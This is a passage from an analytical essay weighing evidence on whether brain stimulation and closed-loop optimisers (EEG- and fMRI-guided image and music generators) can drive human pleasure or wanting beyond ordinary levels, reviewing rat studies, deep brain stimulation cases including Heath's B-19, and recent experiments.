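One sign is that the same electrodes make rats hungry. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that began eating when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate, and the experimenters could not produce the eating without the reward. Olds had similarly found that stimulation through a forebrain electrode increased a rat's eating by almost half, and that the rat pressed for this stimulation more than 1,000 times an hour. This puzzled him because the standard theory held that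 a reward is whatever reduces a drive such as hunger, and this reward apparently increased hunger. The result is less puzzling if the current makes the rat want things, including food when food is available and more current when there is a pedal. This doesn't rule out pleasure, though. Olds pointed out that a stimulus that sets off sexual behaviour might be expected to be rewarding, and the same could be true of one that sets off eating.

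Drugs provide another sign. Chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser that blocks dopamine receptors, completely stopped one rat from stimulating the back of its hypothalamus, at every level of current tested. It had very little effect on rats with electrodes in the front of the hypothalamus, so it was not just making them too sleepy to press. Since such drugs seem to leave liking intact, the pressing that this one stopped probably depended largely on wanting. (Chlorpromazine blocks other receptors as well, and the sites where it did little may work differently.)

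The effect of the current also depended on the animal's other needs. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain, pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when it had received testosterone. Without testosterone, it did not press even for 55 microamperes. Across 16 animals, sites where hunger made a rat press more tended to be sites where testosterone made it press less, and vice versa. These results do not fit the popular idea of a single pleasure centre. Olds thought that the reward system was divided into subsystems for food, sex and other drives. If he was right, an electrode may produce something closer to a powerful, specific appetite than to general bliss.

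### Heath's patients

People can report what stimulation feels like, but unfortunately the best-known reports come from the work of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. The Tulane programme began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*).

The most famous of these patients was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalised repeatedly for suicidal depression. Moan and Heath (1972) reported in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that septal stimulation gave him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. For limited periods he could stimulate several parts of his own brain with a push-button device. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*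 quotes Heath's figures of 1,200 presses in a three-hour session on one occasion, and 1,500 and 900 on two others. He protested whenever the staff took the device away.

The first of these sessions averaged one press every nine seconds, or 400 an hour, less than a tenth of the rate Olds often recorded from the back of the rat hypothalamus. Press counts are no safer a guide to pleasure in people than in rats. *ELECTRICAL SELF-STIMULATION OF THE BRAIN IN MAN*, which Heath published in 1963 about two earlier patients, concluded that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. B-19's 1,200 presses may therefore not show how much he was enjoying himself. He did say that it felt good, which is better evidence than the number of presses.

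There are reasons to distrust even those. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he had good reason to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. Heath wanted to make him heterosexual, at a time when American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a disorder. He showed B-19 pornography, then paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while the staff stimulated his septal region. Heath declared the experiment a success and said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review cast doubt on Heath's claim of lasting change. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, who had run the 20-day rat experiment, accused Heath of working without controls and interpreting his data to fit what he wanted to find.

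There are also reasons to doubt the rest of the programme. In an early study of 19 people with schizophrenia, Heath counted 13 as clearly improved. The New York Review of Books notes that other psychiatrists objected to the lack of an adequate control group, and that two patients had died of brain abscesses after the operation. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a supposed brainwashing drug for the CIA, including on a prisoner. According to Baumeister, nearly all published accounts of the Tulane work were nevertheless favourable for almost twenty years.

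The case of B-19 does not prove that a strong enough reward can change something as basic as sexual orientation, which is the kind of preference shift the sceptical argument depends on. Nobody independently measured his preferences before or after, there was nobody to compare him with, and the man who reported the change had also promised it.

### Portenoy's patient

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports a case that is much more credible, partly because the doctors had not been hoping for such an effect. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current with a dial. She soon found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest at about 75% of the maximum with short bursts at full power.

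Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical description of the patient at length. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her own hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current, and kept using it even though full power gave her episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. The pleasure was never complete, because the short bursts did not lead to orgasm. In the two years before the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

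This is the clearest human example of what the argument predicts, but the electrode was in a part of the thalamus that normally relays touch and other bodily sensations, not in one of the classic reward areas. Brain scans showed that the current increased activity in both halves of the brain, so the effect may not have come from the electrode site itself.

While the current was on, her left side also became weak and numb, and her verbal abilities declined. Her level of cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, went up, and her pupils widened. Pupil diameter is one of the signals that Karpathy suggested a video generator could maximise, so an optimiser trained on it would have scored these sessions highly.

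### Euphoria at four volts

Deep brain stimulation has since become an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors have tried it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A battery under the skin of the chest sends regular pulses to electrodes in the brain, and a doctor usually chooses the setting. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published the case of a 33-year-old German man with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had come to hospital for a new battery. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts how Synofzik then went through the settings and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

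| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At four volts, the patient compared the feeling to being high on drugs. The two men settled on three, where both his happiness and his anxiety were about normal. The next day he asked whether he could go home on a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, arguing that a person needs room for natural changes of mood. The patient gave in. He later stopped attending his check-ups, and Nautilus could not say what became of him.

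The man's ratings of how he felt are better evidence of pleasure than any number of lever presses, which show only what a subject will do. They are also evidence that current in the human nucleus accumbens can change such ratings within minutes, by most of the length of the scale. However, he may well have known when the voltage went up, and ratings from a single session cannot show whether he would still have been at 10 after a month. The fifth volt brought his anxiety back, so the best setting for him was somewhere below the maximum, and an optimiser that measured his anxiety as well as his euphoria would have stopped there.

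Synofzik and his colleagues saw nothing inherently unethical in raising someone's happiness with an electrode, but they objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the patient enough to justify the risk and expense. They compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, whose settings patients do not choose. Nautilus points out that the comparison is imperfect, because most people know far more about their own mood than about regulating a heartbeat.

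### The patients who did not become compulsive

Most patients with electrodes in reward areas have had much duller experiences than B-19, Portenoy's patient and the man in Tübingen, whose cases alone would suggest that such electrodes reliably produce ecstasy.

Other doctors tried to repeat Heath's septal stimulation in people with severe pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes two attempts. In the first, only one of six patients got satisfactory relief, while the others felt more comfortable but still noticed the pain. In the second, 12 of 19 got partial relief, and stronger current brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another doctor noted flushing, tingling and nausea. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* adds that surgeons mostly abandoned the septal area after the first attempt failed to reproduce Heath's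 results. They would have had little reason to abandon it if stimulation reliably produced bliss in people with severe pain.

Results from the nucleus accumbens vary as well. *Single Electrode Deep Brain Stimulation with Dual Targeting at Dual Frequency* includes a 49-year-old man with pain after a stroke who had electrodes in the accumbens and in two other areas. The accumbens stimulation did not help him and his doctors soon turned it off, but three years later he was still using stimulation in the other two areas. In a series of ten people with depression who had accumbens electrodes, half had improved substantially after a year. That is a good result for people whom other treatments had failed, but the other half were still about as depressed as before, despite receiving current in one of the brain's main reward areas.

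The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer's patients are perhaps the most telling, because his team stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus. Rats work as hard to stimulate this tract as they do to stimulate any other part of the brain. Schläpfer told Nautilus that he had never seen hypomania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy) in these patients. At worst, too much current gave them a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different area, had a patient with a history of alcohol problems who went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated. She never did, and Mayberg had to tell her to stop waiting.

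Unlike the rats, most of these patients had no button. A doctor set the current and it stayed on, so they could not have become compulsive users even if the stimulation had been irresistible. But Portenoy's patient had a dial, and a man with Parkinson's disease, in a 2005 case described by Mind Hacks, could switch his stimulator on and off. He got a pleasant, morphine-like sensation when he did, and became rather fond of it. Continuous stimulation may also feel different from a burst that one has just chosen, just as a constant smell fades from notice.

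A small sample can also miss rare reactions. Even if none of the 25 septal pain patients became a compulsive user, the true rate of compulsive use could still be about one in nine. If the rate were r, the chance of seeing no cases in 25 people would be (1 − r)²⁵, which falls to 5% only when r reaches about 0.11. Doctors write up cases like Portenoy's because they are unusual, so the published successes and disasters can't be used to estimate the rate either.

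### Tolerance and satiation

The effect of brain stimulation could wear off in two ways. *Satiation* is losing interest during a session, as one does with food. *Tolerance* is needing a stronger dose after repeated use to get the same effect. Popular accounts often combine the two when they claim that stimulation never wears off. An article on wireheading in the online magazine Motherboard, for example, says that people cannot develop a tolerance to it as they do to drugs. If stimulation never wore off, it would be more dangerous than almost any natural pleasure, because a person would never have had enough.

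Satiation depends on where the electrode is. When Olds let rats press continuously for 48 hours, those with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down sharply. One with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. B-19's favourite electrode was also in the septal region, but the one session whose length Heath reported lasted only three hours, so we don't know whether he would have lost interest in a longer one.

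The evidence on tolerance is stronger than the Motherboard article requires, but it comes only from rats. Olds found that rats allowed to stimulate themselves for an hour a day kept up the same rate for as many months as he tested them. That result alone is weaker than it seems, because he used currents well above the minimum needed. One of his septal rats pressed equally fast at 10 microamperes and at 150, so it could have become much less sensitive to a strong current without pressing any less. But Olds also tested that rat across the whole range of currents every day for eight months, and its response stayed the same, including the 10-microampere threshold, so it did not develop a tolerance, at least as far as its pressing shows.

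There is no comparable evidence from people. Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator to get more current, which might mean that the old level no longer satisfied her or that she had always wanted more than the device would give. The man in Tübingen asked for a higher setting after one day at three volts, which is early for tolerance, and he had just experienced four volts. Mayberg predicts that stimulating the reward system will produce patients who "demand more and more current", but this prediction is based on what is known about addiction rather than on findings about electrodes.

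### Stimulation without surgery

All these effects are rare because they require surgery. According to Nautilus, a stimulator costs $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000. Few healthy people would have brain surgery to feel a little happier. Focused ultrasound could make the effects more common because it works without surgery. It sends sound waves through the skull that meet at a small spot deep in the brain. Researchers have begun to aim it at the human nucleus accumbens, often hoping to reduce drug cravings.

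Success at this would not provide a non-invasive pleasure button. A treatment that makes addicts want their drug less reduces wanting, whereas wirehead stories depend on increasing it. A change in how quickly people learn from rewards would not show how good the rewards felt unless the participants also rated them. Trials of craving need a sham condition, in which people wear the equipment but receive no ultrasound, because people who volunteer for a new brain treatment have good reason to expect it to work.

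### Self-control in the people who could press

Portenoy's patient neglected her family for an electrode, and this one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that no human being would. Her doctors concluded from it that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Her case doesn't show how common this would be among healthy people, because she had been living with pain bad enough to justify brain surgery. The device was meant to relieve that pain, so she may have spent some of the time using it for that purpose.

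According to the clinical report quoted by Mind Hacks, the patient at times begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short while. She seems to have wanted to be free of the desire for it. If the current had replaced her values with a new one, she would have had no reason to ask for help. This looks more like a failure of self-control, since she still disapproved of the habit but couldn't act on that disapproval for long. She also made some of her choices while the current was impairing her verbal abilities, which makes them an even worse guide to what she valued.

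Her demands for the device's return show that the desire outlasted the stimulation, as the rats' first runs of the day did. They do not show whether it would have faded if someone had kept the device from her for a year, which we would need to know to tell a lasting preference shift from a craving that lasts only as long as the supply. The case of the man in Tübingen does not help distinguish the two. He had felt the best that his scale allowed, accepted a normal setting when his doctor argued for it, and asked only to be a little happier, which many people without brain electrodes also want.

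## Experiments that adjust images and music to brain responses

Karpathy's optimised video would have to act on the brain through the senses, unlike electrodes. Several laboratories have built closed loops that change images or music in response to brain measurements, first in monkeys and later in people. These are the most direct tests of the argument's second premise, that an optimiser can raise a pleasure signal well above its level in ordinary life.

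### One turn of the loop

In this kind of closed loop, a generator produces images or sounds, a person looks or listens, a device records the brain's response, a program scores each recording, and an algorithm uses the scores to decide what the generator makes next.

In *The VEP Booster*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran such a loop on five people. Their generator had learned to draw stripes, checkerboards and patterns of varying brightness. It first produced 50 images, and the team kept the five that differed most from one another. Each image flickered four times a second while a headset with seven electrodes recorded EEG. The score combined the strength of the brain's electrical response at that frequency with the ratio of that response to background activity. The algorithm then mixed the lists of numbers behind the two highest-scoring images and changed some entries at random. The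 generator turned the results into 20 new images, and the team again showed the five most varied.

Each of the eight rounds took 37.5 minutes, for a total of five hours. By the last round, the response was on average 76.5% stronger than the response to natural images, which showed no steady rise over the same period. This is a large effect, but the target was unusually easy because the visual cortex responds reliably to flicker and the electrodes sat directly over it. Even so, the response levelled off before the end and then fell slightly, perhaps because the participants' eyes were tired.

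Noise in the scores can make a loop look successful when it isn't. Suppose an experimenter shows 100 equally good images in ten rounds of ten, and their scores vary only because of noise. The best score so far will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average after the first round and about 2.5 after the tenth, although the images haven't improved. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by measuring the top-scoring images again, or by running a second loop on random scores, as Valevicius did with frightening images.

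The method comes from research on visual neurons. Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, connected an image generator to electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques and used a genetic algorithm to evolve images that made chosen neurons fire strongly. Bashivan and colleagues (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, made images by following the gradient of a model that predicts neural responses, then showed them to monkeys. They found that these images could push neurons beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. But a neuron that responds to a curve or a colour can fire at its maximum without the animal enjoying the image.

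### Steering towards a recorded brain state

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, define the best image, u*, as

u* = argmax_u sim( f(g(u)), y_target )

Here g(u) is the EEG that an image u evokes, and f is a program that reduces the EEG to a list of features. The list y_target contains the same features for the brain state that the experimenter wants to produce. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Argmax" picks the image whose EEG features are most similar to y_target.

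This objective can't take anyone beyond the target state. If y_target came from a recording of someone looking at a favourite photograph, a perfect search would find an image with the same effect, and the score couldn't rise any further. Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude, so a faint version of the target pattern scores as highly as a strong one. An optimiser meant to produce more pleasure than ordinary life does would need a score with no upper limit, such as the strength of a response.

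The brain provides no derivatives, so Li and colleagues use a *surrogate*, a simple model of how the score depends on the image, which they refit as new scores arrive. They represent each image by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that places images with similar content close together. For a new embedding z, the surrogate predicts the score

ŝ(z) = k(z, Z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

Z contains the embeddings already tried, and y contains their scores. The vector k(z, Z) measures how similar the new image is to each earlier one, K measures how similar the earlier ones are to each other, and I is the identity matrix. λ allows for noise, and a larger λ makes the prediction follow individual scores less closely. This model, called a Gaussian process, predicts a score from a weighted combination of past scores, and the most similar images usually have the most influence.

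Unlike the brain, this formula has a gradient, so the program can take a small step towards a higher predicted score and have the generator draw the result. It then adds the new image's actual score to y. The formula is only reliable near images that already have scores, so Li and colleagues use it to choose the next small step rather than to find the best image in one go. Their loop also combines the embeddings of successful images and brings in unused ones, which keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of picture.

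Most of their tests involved no living viewer. They trained encoding models on existing EEG recordings from ten people and ran the loop against the predictions. The best model's predictions correlated with the real recordings at 0.34, when noise in the recordings would allow at least about 0.39. In one test, the loop tried to reproduce the EEG of a target image:

| What guided the search | Similarity to the target's EEG | Similarity to the target image |
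|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random images) | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Simulated EEG | 0.546 | 0.707 |
| The target image itself | 0.544 | 0.784 |

The EEG score improved only slightly, although the images came to resemble the target much more closely. Searching with the target image itself produced a still closer resemblance but no better EEG score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different images can evoke similar EEG. An optimiser for pleasure could have the same problem, since an image that delights someone and one that only produces similar voltages might both score highly.

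The team also ran the loop on ten people. Each participant memorised a picture for a minute, then looked at other images for five seconds each while their EEG guided the search. The participants' ratings of how closely the images resembled the memorised picture rose over the rounds. This shows that live EEG can steer an image generator in a direction that people can confirm. But the objective was resemblance to a picture, not pleasure. The team excluded four of the ten from some analyses because of poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for excluding them.

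A separate experiment did try to improve how people felt. The same number of participants looked at each image for two seconds and rated their feelings from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The experiment used these ratings as feedback, without EEG. Over ten rounds, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The result therefore supports using people's own reports to search for pleasant images, which needs no brain-computer interface and is roughly what a platform already does with a "like" button.

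Even the rise in ratings is hard to interpret. The starting pool of 127 images came mostly from a database that psychologists use to evoke particular emotions, including unpleasant ones. If 30% of the images rated 0.1 and the rest averaged 0.6, the overall average would be 0.45, and removing the unpleasant images would raise it to 0.6. Li and colleagues report no comparison with random images or with the best images in the pool for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the loop produced anything better than what it started with.

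### Generating attractive faces

In Spape's study of attractive faces, the team recorded EEG from 30 participants while they looked at computer-generated faces. They used each person's responses to find a point in the generator's latent space that should produce a face that person would find attractive. In a double-blind evaluation, participants judged the EEG-guided faces more attractive than matched controls. An optimiser that changes only the EEG score can't pass this kind of test, because the person also has to judge the face attractive.

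Attractiveness isn't quite the same as pleasure, because people can recognise that a face is attractive without feeling much. EEG signals also respond strongly to many things that hold a person's attention. The study used other generated faces as controls. To support the argument's second premise, the new face would have to give someone more pleasure than the most attractive faces they already see, and preferably more than the face of someone they love.

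The study also didn't push the generator very hard, because it collected responses before producing a result. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier method from the same research group averages the latent codes of images. If Spape's faces were made similarly, they are averages of faces the person already liked. Averaging is a good way to find someone's taste, but repeated selection can move further from the starting material.

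### A playlist guided by the ear

The best experiment for comparing brain feedback with ordinary personalisation uses music. In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) tried to produce *chills*, the shivers or goosebumps that sometimes accompany intense pleasure in music. Their system uses feedback from in-ear EEG sensors to choose existing songs rather than generate new ones.

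Twenty-four people each listened to three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen. Each song lasted 90 seconds. The participants pressed a key whenever they felt a chill, then rated their pleasure from 0 to 100. The researchers used these sessions to build two models for each person:

- an acoustic model, which predicted the person's pleasure from the sound of a song;
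- an EEG model, which learned to tell brain activity during the person's own songs from activity during the other participant's songs.

The acoustic model ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. The system then played each person four playlists of seven songs, two meant to increase pleasure and two meant to reduce it. For one playlist of each kind, the EEG model estimated the listener's pleasure during the songs, and the system used these estimates to retrain the acoustic model and rank the songs again. The other two playlists kept the original ranking.

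| Playlist | Average number of chills | Average pleasure rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with EEG | 10.50 | 69.5 |
| Raise pleasure, without EEG | 9.50 | 60.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, without EEG | 6.25 | 51.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.90 | 49.2 |

These results cover 20 people, and the chill counts leave out the first song of each playlist. The EEG-guided playlist for raising pleasure produced significantly more chills than the EEG-guided one for reducing it, and significantly higher pleasure ratings than both pleasure-reducing playlists. The comparison with the playlist that used the same acoustic model without EEG matters more, because the pleasure-reducing playlists were designed to be less enjoyable. It showed no significant difference in chills (p = 0.242) or pleasure (p = 0.443). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pleasure ran from about 4 points in favour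 of the playlist without EEG to 22 points in favour of the one with it.

EEG feedback may still be useful. The average advantage of 9.4 points would matter if it were real, but the experiment was too small to establish it. If the true effect is as large as the average suggests, relative to how much people varied, a study would need about 70 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it corrected for the other comparisons.

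Keio University's press release, *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026), nevertheless says the results "conclusively demonstrated" that the EEG playlist was superior to the others. It also says the system outperformed methods based on acoustics alone, and Nautilus' *How Brain-Scanning Earbuds Could Build the Perfect Playlist* (2026) repeats this. That second claim is true of the averages, but the direct tests of chills and pleasure don't support it.

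The EEG model did give higher estimates of pleasure for the EEG-guided playlist than for the one based on acoustics alone. This is weak evidence that the guidance worked, because the same model had guided the choice of songs. Its estimates also differed from the listeners' ratings in another comparison. Of the two playlists made without EEG, listeners rated the pleasure-raising one nine points above the pleasure-reducing one. The model's estimate was slightly lower for the pleasure-raising one, though that small difference could have been noise.

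One possible reason is that the EEG model learned to distinguish a person's own songs from somebody else's, rather than learning pleasure directly. People know their own songs better and have more memories attached to them. The model classified 73.6% of held-out recordings correctly, but these were only 10% of the total, less than the data for one of the six songs. The test recordings must therefore have come from songs also used in training, so the model may have recognised particular songs as well as enjoyment. An optimiser using this signal could favour familiar music.

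The songs that participants chose themselves received an average pleasure rating of 86.1, compared with 69.5 for the best playlist. They also produced 20.7 chills, which is about seven per song if that is the total for three songs. The EEG-guided playlist produced fewer than two per song. The comparison isn't exact, because participants rated the playlists as a whole and had picked their own songs because those songs gave them chills. But it is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to use the system, since they already have their favourite songs.

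Music also complicates the distinction between liking and wanting. Kondoh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people felt more chills and pleasure from music after taking a drug that increases dopamine activity than after taking one that blocks it. In another, an opioid drug increased skin conductance but not reported chills. The taste experiments in rats suggested instead that opioids affect liking and dopamine affects wanting. Perhaps dopamine contributes to musical pleasure through anticipation, or perhaps people who rate a song highly are partly reporting that they want to hear more of it. Either way, we may not be able to infer from findings about sugar which brain signal an optimiser should use for music.

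### Music that the listener controls

*A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation* (Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that generates new music continuously, whereas the Keio system can only pick from a catalogue. The program takes two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how positive the music should sound and one for how energetic, and uses them to set the harmony, tempo, rhythm, pitch and loudness of a small virtual ensemble of piano, cello and bass. In an initial test with 11 listeners, changing the numbers changed how people said the music made them feel, though this worked better for energy than for positivity.

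In the closed-loop experiment, five men first completed a three-minute calibration that included happy and sad music, while a 14-channel headset recorded their EEG. The researchers trained a classifier on these recordings to distinguish the two states. The system then estimated the listener's state every half second and set the numbers controlling the music's happiness and energy equal to that estimate, so a happy reading produced happier and more energetic music.

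The participants had to make the music happier or sadder without moving, and nobody told them how. They all tried to do this by recalling emotional events or imagining future ones. Preliminary results suggested that they could control the music this way. However, the classifier's accuracy averaged only 58.4% in the first session and 64.9% in the second. For one person, accuracy had to exceed 58.75% to be significantly better than chance, so the control can't have been very precise.

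This system doesn't search for the music that would make its listener happiest. It reflects the listener's state back as sound, and the participants decided which way to take it. The reflection could still strengthen a mood. Suppose a person's own thoughts contribute an amount e to their happiness m, and the music adds a fraction c of whatever happiness the system detects. Then

m = e + cm, so m = e/(1 − c).

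If c is 0.3, happiness settles at about 1.4 times e. In this simple model, happiness grows without limit only if the music adds at least as much happiness as the system detects. The experiment didn't estimate c, but the calculation shows why feedback between pleasant music and a pleasant mood can level off.

If the update rule for the same EEG headset selected music to maximise a happiness score, the listener could no longer steer towards sadness by remembering something sad, because the system would change the music to raise the score again. Someone who wants to grieve, or just hear a sad song, has a good reason to prefer a system they can steer. *A groove brain-music interface for enhancing individual experience of urge to move* describes another objective for in-ear EEG, the pleasurable urge to move to music. People may want to maximise this urge at a party but not on a train.

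### Driving the amygdala

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used fMRI to target the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion that lies too deep for scalp EEG. The researchers optimised the images in advance, so the generator received no feedback from participants during the experiment. The method could form part of a closed loop if the researchers retrained their models on the results.

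Chen and colleagues started from recordings of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. For each person, they trained one encoding model to guide the search for images and another to check the results. An image selected because of an error in the first model is less likely to produce the same error in the second, though both models learned from the same recordings and could share some errors. To make the predictions apply to new people, they averaged the models across the eight people.

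The team then assembled five groups of 65 images. Three groups were photographs chosen from a pool of 72,000 because their predicted amygdala response was very high, very low or close to zero. For the other two, the optimiser started from the photographs with a near-zero prediction and changed their content to raise or lower the predicted response. Six new participants saw all 325 images twice, for two seconds at a time. A seventh moved too much in the scanner for their data to be usable.

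The images optimised upwards activated the amygdala more than the neutral photographs they had started as. This is an achievement because it worked in people whose brain data had not been used to build the models. But the best natural photographs also activated the amygdala more than the neutral ones, and the optimised images did not activate it significantly more than those did (p = 0.870). If the two groups were equally effective, a difference at least this large would appear about 87% of the time. The result gives no sign that the optimiser had found anything stronger than an existing photograph, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equal. Amygdala responses to the images optimised downwards did not differ significantly from responses to the neutral photographs (p = 0.088).

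The tests compared images after averaging the responses of the six participants. The very small p-values for the successful comparisons therefore mean that the result would probably hold for other images of the same kind. They provide much less evidence about how often it would hold in other people, because six is a small sample.

Most of the upwardly optimised images showed faces with strong expressions, such as smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. The best natural photographs were similar. Neuroscientists already associated such faces with the amygdala, but nobody had told the optimiser to look for them. Chen and colleagues stopped each search early, at 95% of the largest predicted change, because later images often became very similar to one another. A company that optimised its generator without stopping early might therefore get a feed of nearly interchangeable faces, which viewers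 would presumably tire of.

These results do not measure pleasure. The amygdala is known for its role in learning fear, so an increase in its activity could accompany a threat as easily as something pleasant. Participants pressed a button when an image repeated, but the study compares only their brain responses and includes no ratings of how the images felt. The upwardly optimised images also produced more activity in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex than the best photographs did. That area carries some information about pleasantness, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra activity may reflect greater effort by the brain to recognise images that looked somewhat unnatural, rather than greater enjoyment.

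They also suggest that models of individual people might do better than the average of eight. There is some reason to expect this in visual areas. When they optimised images for an area that responds to faces, the results for two of the original eight people featured young children, while another person's showed groups of adults. The natural photographs that the models ranked highest for each person differed in largely the same way. Their earlier work also found that images tailored to one person could produce stronger responses in some of that person's visual areas than images tailored to others. Nobody has yet shown that the same is true of the amygdala, where the signal is noisier, or that a stronger response would feel better.

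### When the viewer resists

The participants in these experiments had no reason to oppose the system. *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* proposes testing a generator against a person who resists it. The person first rates how strongly various images evoke a particular mental state. A program then learns to detect that state from fMRI and to relate its strength to the content of the images. Each time the person hides or avoids the state, the generator uses the new scan to try again.

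The proposal warns that a search assistant could show people fabricated images that make them angry or frightened, or that encourage particular beliefs, while appearing only to improve their search results. It also suggests that malicious actors might control people's internal representations from outside, severely breaching their "right to human integrity". The first danger doesn't require brain measurement, since images can frighten people without it. The second is much more speculative, since the proposal has no results to support it and notes that an inaccurate decoder could send the process in unpredictable directions.

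The most worrying evidence the proposal cites comes from *decoded neurofeedback*, a different method in which researchers reward people for producing a chosen pattern of brain activity without telling them what the pattern represents. The proposal says its team has used this method in earlier experiments to change people's preferences for faces, without the participants intending or noticing the change. This is closer to a preference shift than anything the image and music loops have produced. However, the method involves rewarding brain patterns inside an fMRI scanner, and preferring one face over another is very different from wanting generated video more than one's friends.

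The proposal also discusses the distress that a loop for maximising fear might cause. One remedy it suggests is working on the brain patterns without making the person consciously experience the feared object. This may well be kinder to a patient who has agreed to treatment. But someone who has not agreed can look away or leave only if they notice what is happening, and a method that works outside awareness would remove that defence. A test of resistance should therefore include people who don't know what the system is trying to do and have agreed not to be told.

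### How far the experiments are from the claim

The experiments differ most in what they maximised and in what they compared the result with:

| Experiment | People analysed | Exposure | Objective | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 5 | 5 hours | EEG response to flicker | 76.5% stronger | Natural images |
| Li and colleagues, emotion experiment | 10 | Ten rounds | The person's own rating | 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Earlier rounds |
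| Spape's study | 30 | One set of faces | EEG response to attractive faces | Faces judged more attractive | Matched generated faces |
| Kondoh and colleagues | 20 | 10.5 minutes per playlist | Pleasure estimated from EEG | 9.4 points higher out of 100, not significant | Playlist without EEG |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | About 42 minutes of scanning | Predicted amygdala activity | No detectable advantage | Best natural photographs |

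The largest percentage gain was for flicker, where the signal was easiest to measure and had the least to do with enjoyment. Only the amygdala experiment directly compared optimised material with the best natural material found in a large search, and it showed no gain from optimisation. In the Keio study, people's favourite songs did better than the optimised playlists, although the favourites were not one of the conditions the study set out to compare. None of these experiments has produced material that people enjoy more than the best they already have.

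These failures are weak evidence about what a much larger system could do. A seven-song playlist gives the optimiser at most six chances to improve, and Li and colleagues' emotion experiment ran for only ten rounds. A streaming company could collect feedback from the same person every day for years, and its generator would have far more options than a catalogue of chart songs. But the person would also change, and a song that once caused chills might stop doing so after a hundred hearings. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether the added feedback and options would outweigh such changes.

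Longer experiments would also need a better measure of success than the rating scales in these studies. If someone's favourite songs already score 86 out of 100, even a large improvement can add only 14 points. Researchers could instead let people take the system home and, after a week and again after a year, have them choose between the optimised material, their own favourites and an hour with friends. They would still need to ask how much people enjoyed what they chose, since the choices would measure only wanting.

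## Models that predict brain responses without a scan

In most of these experiments, every score had to come from a living person, who gets tired, moves in the scanner and can only stay for a limited time. An encoding model could supply the scores instead. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, at any hour, though each copy isn't necessarily quicker than a person. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, needed 6 to 13 minutes of processor time per clip to analyse one minute of video.

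An encoding model also supplies the derivative that a brain cannot. If f(x) is the activity that the model predicts for a video x, and w holds the weights of a signature of pleasure, the estimated pleasure is s = w·f(x). Its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters θ is

∇s = w · (∂f/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ)

A better encoding model lets the optimisation run without a scanner, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring pleasure, because the weights still have to come from people who have rated how they felt.

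### How TRIBE v2 works

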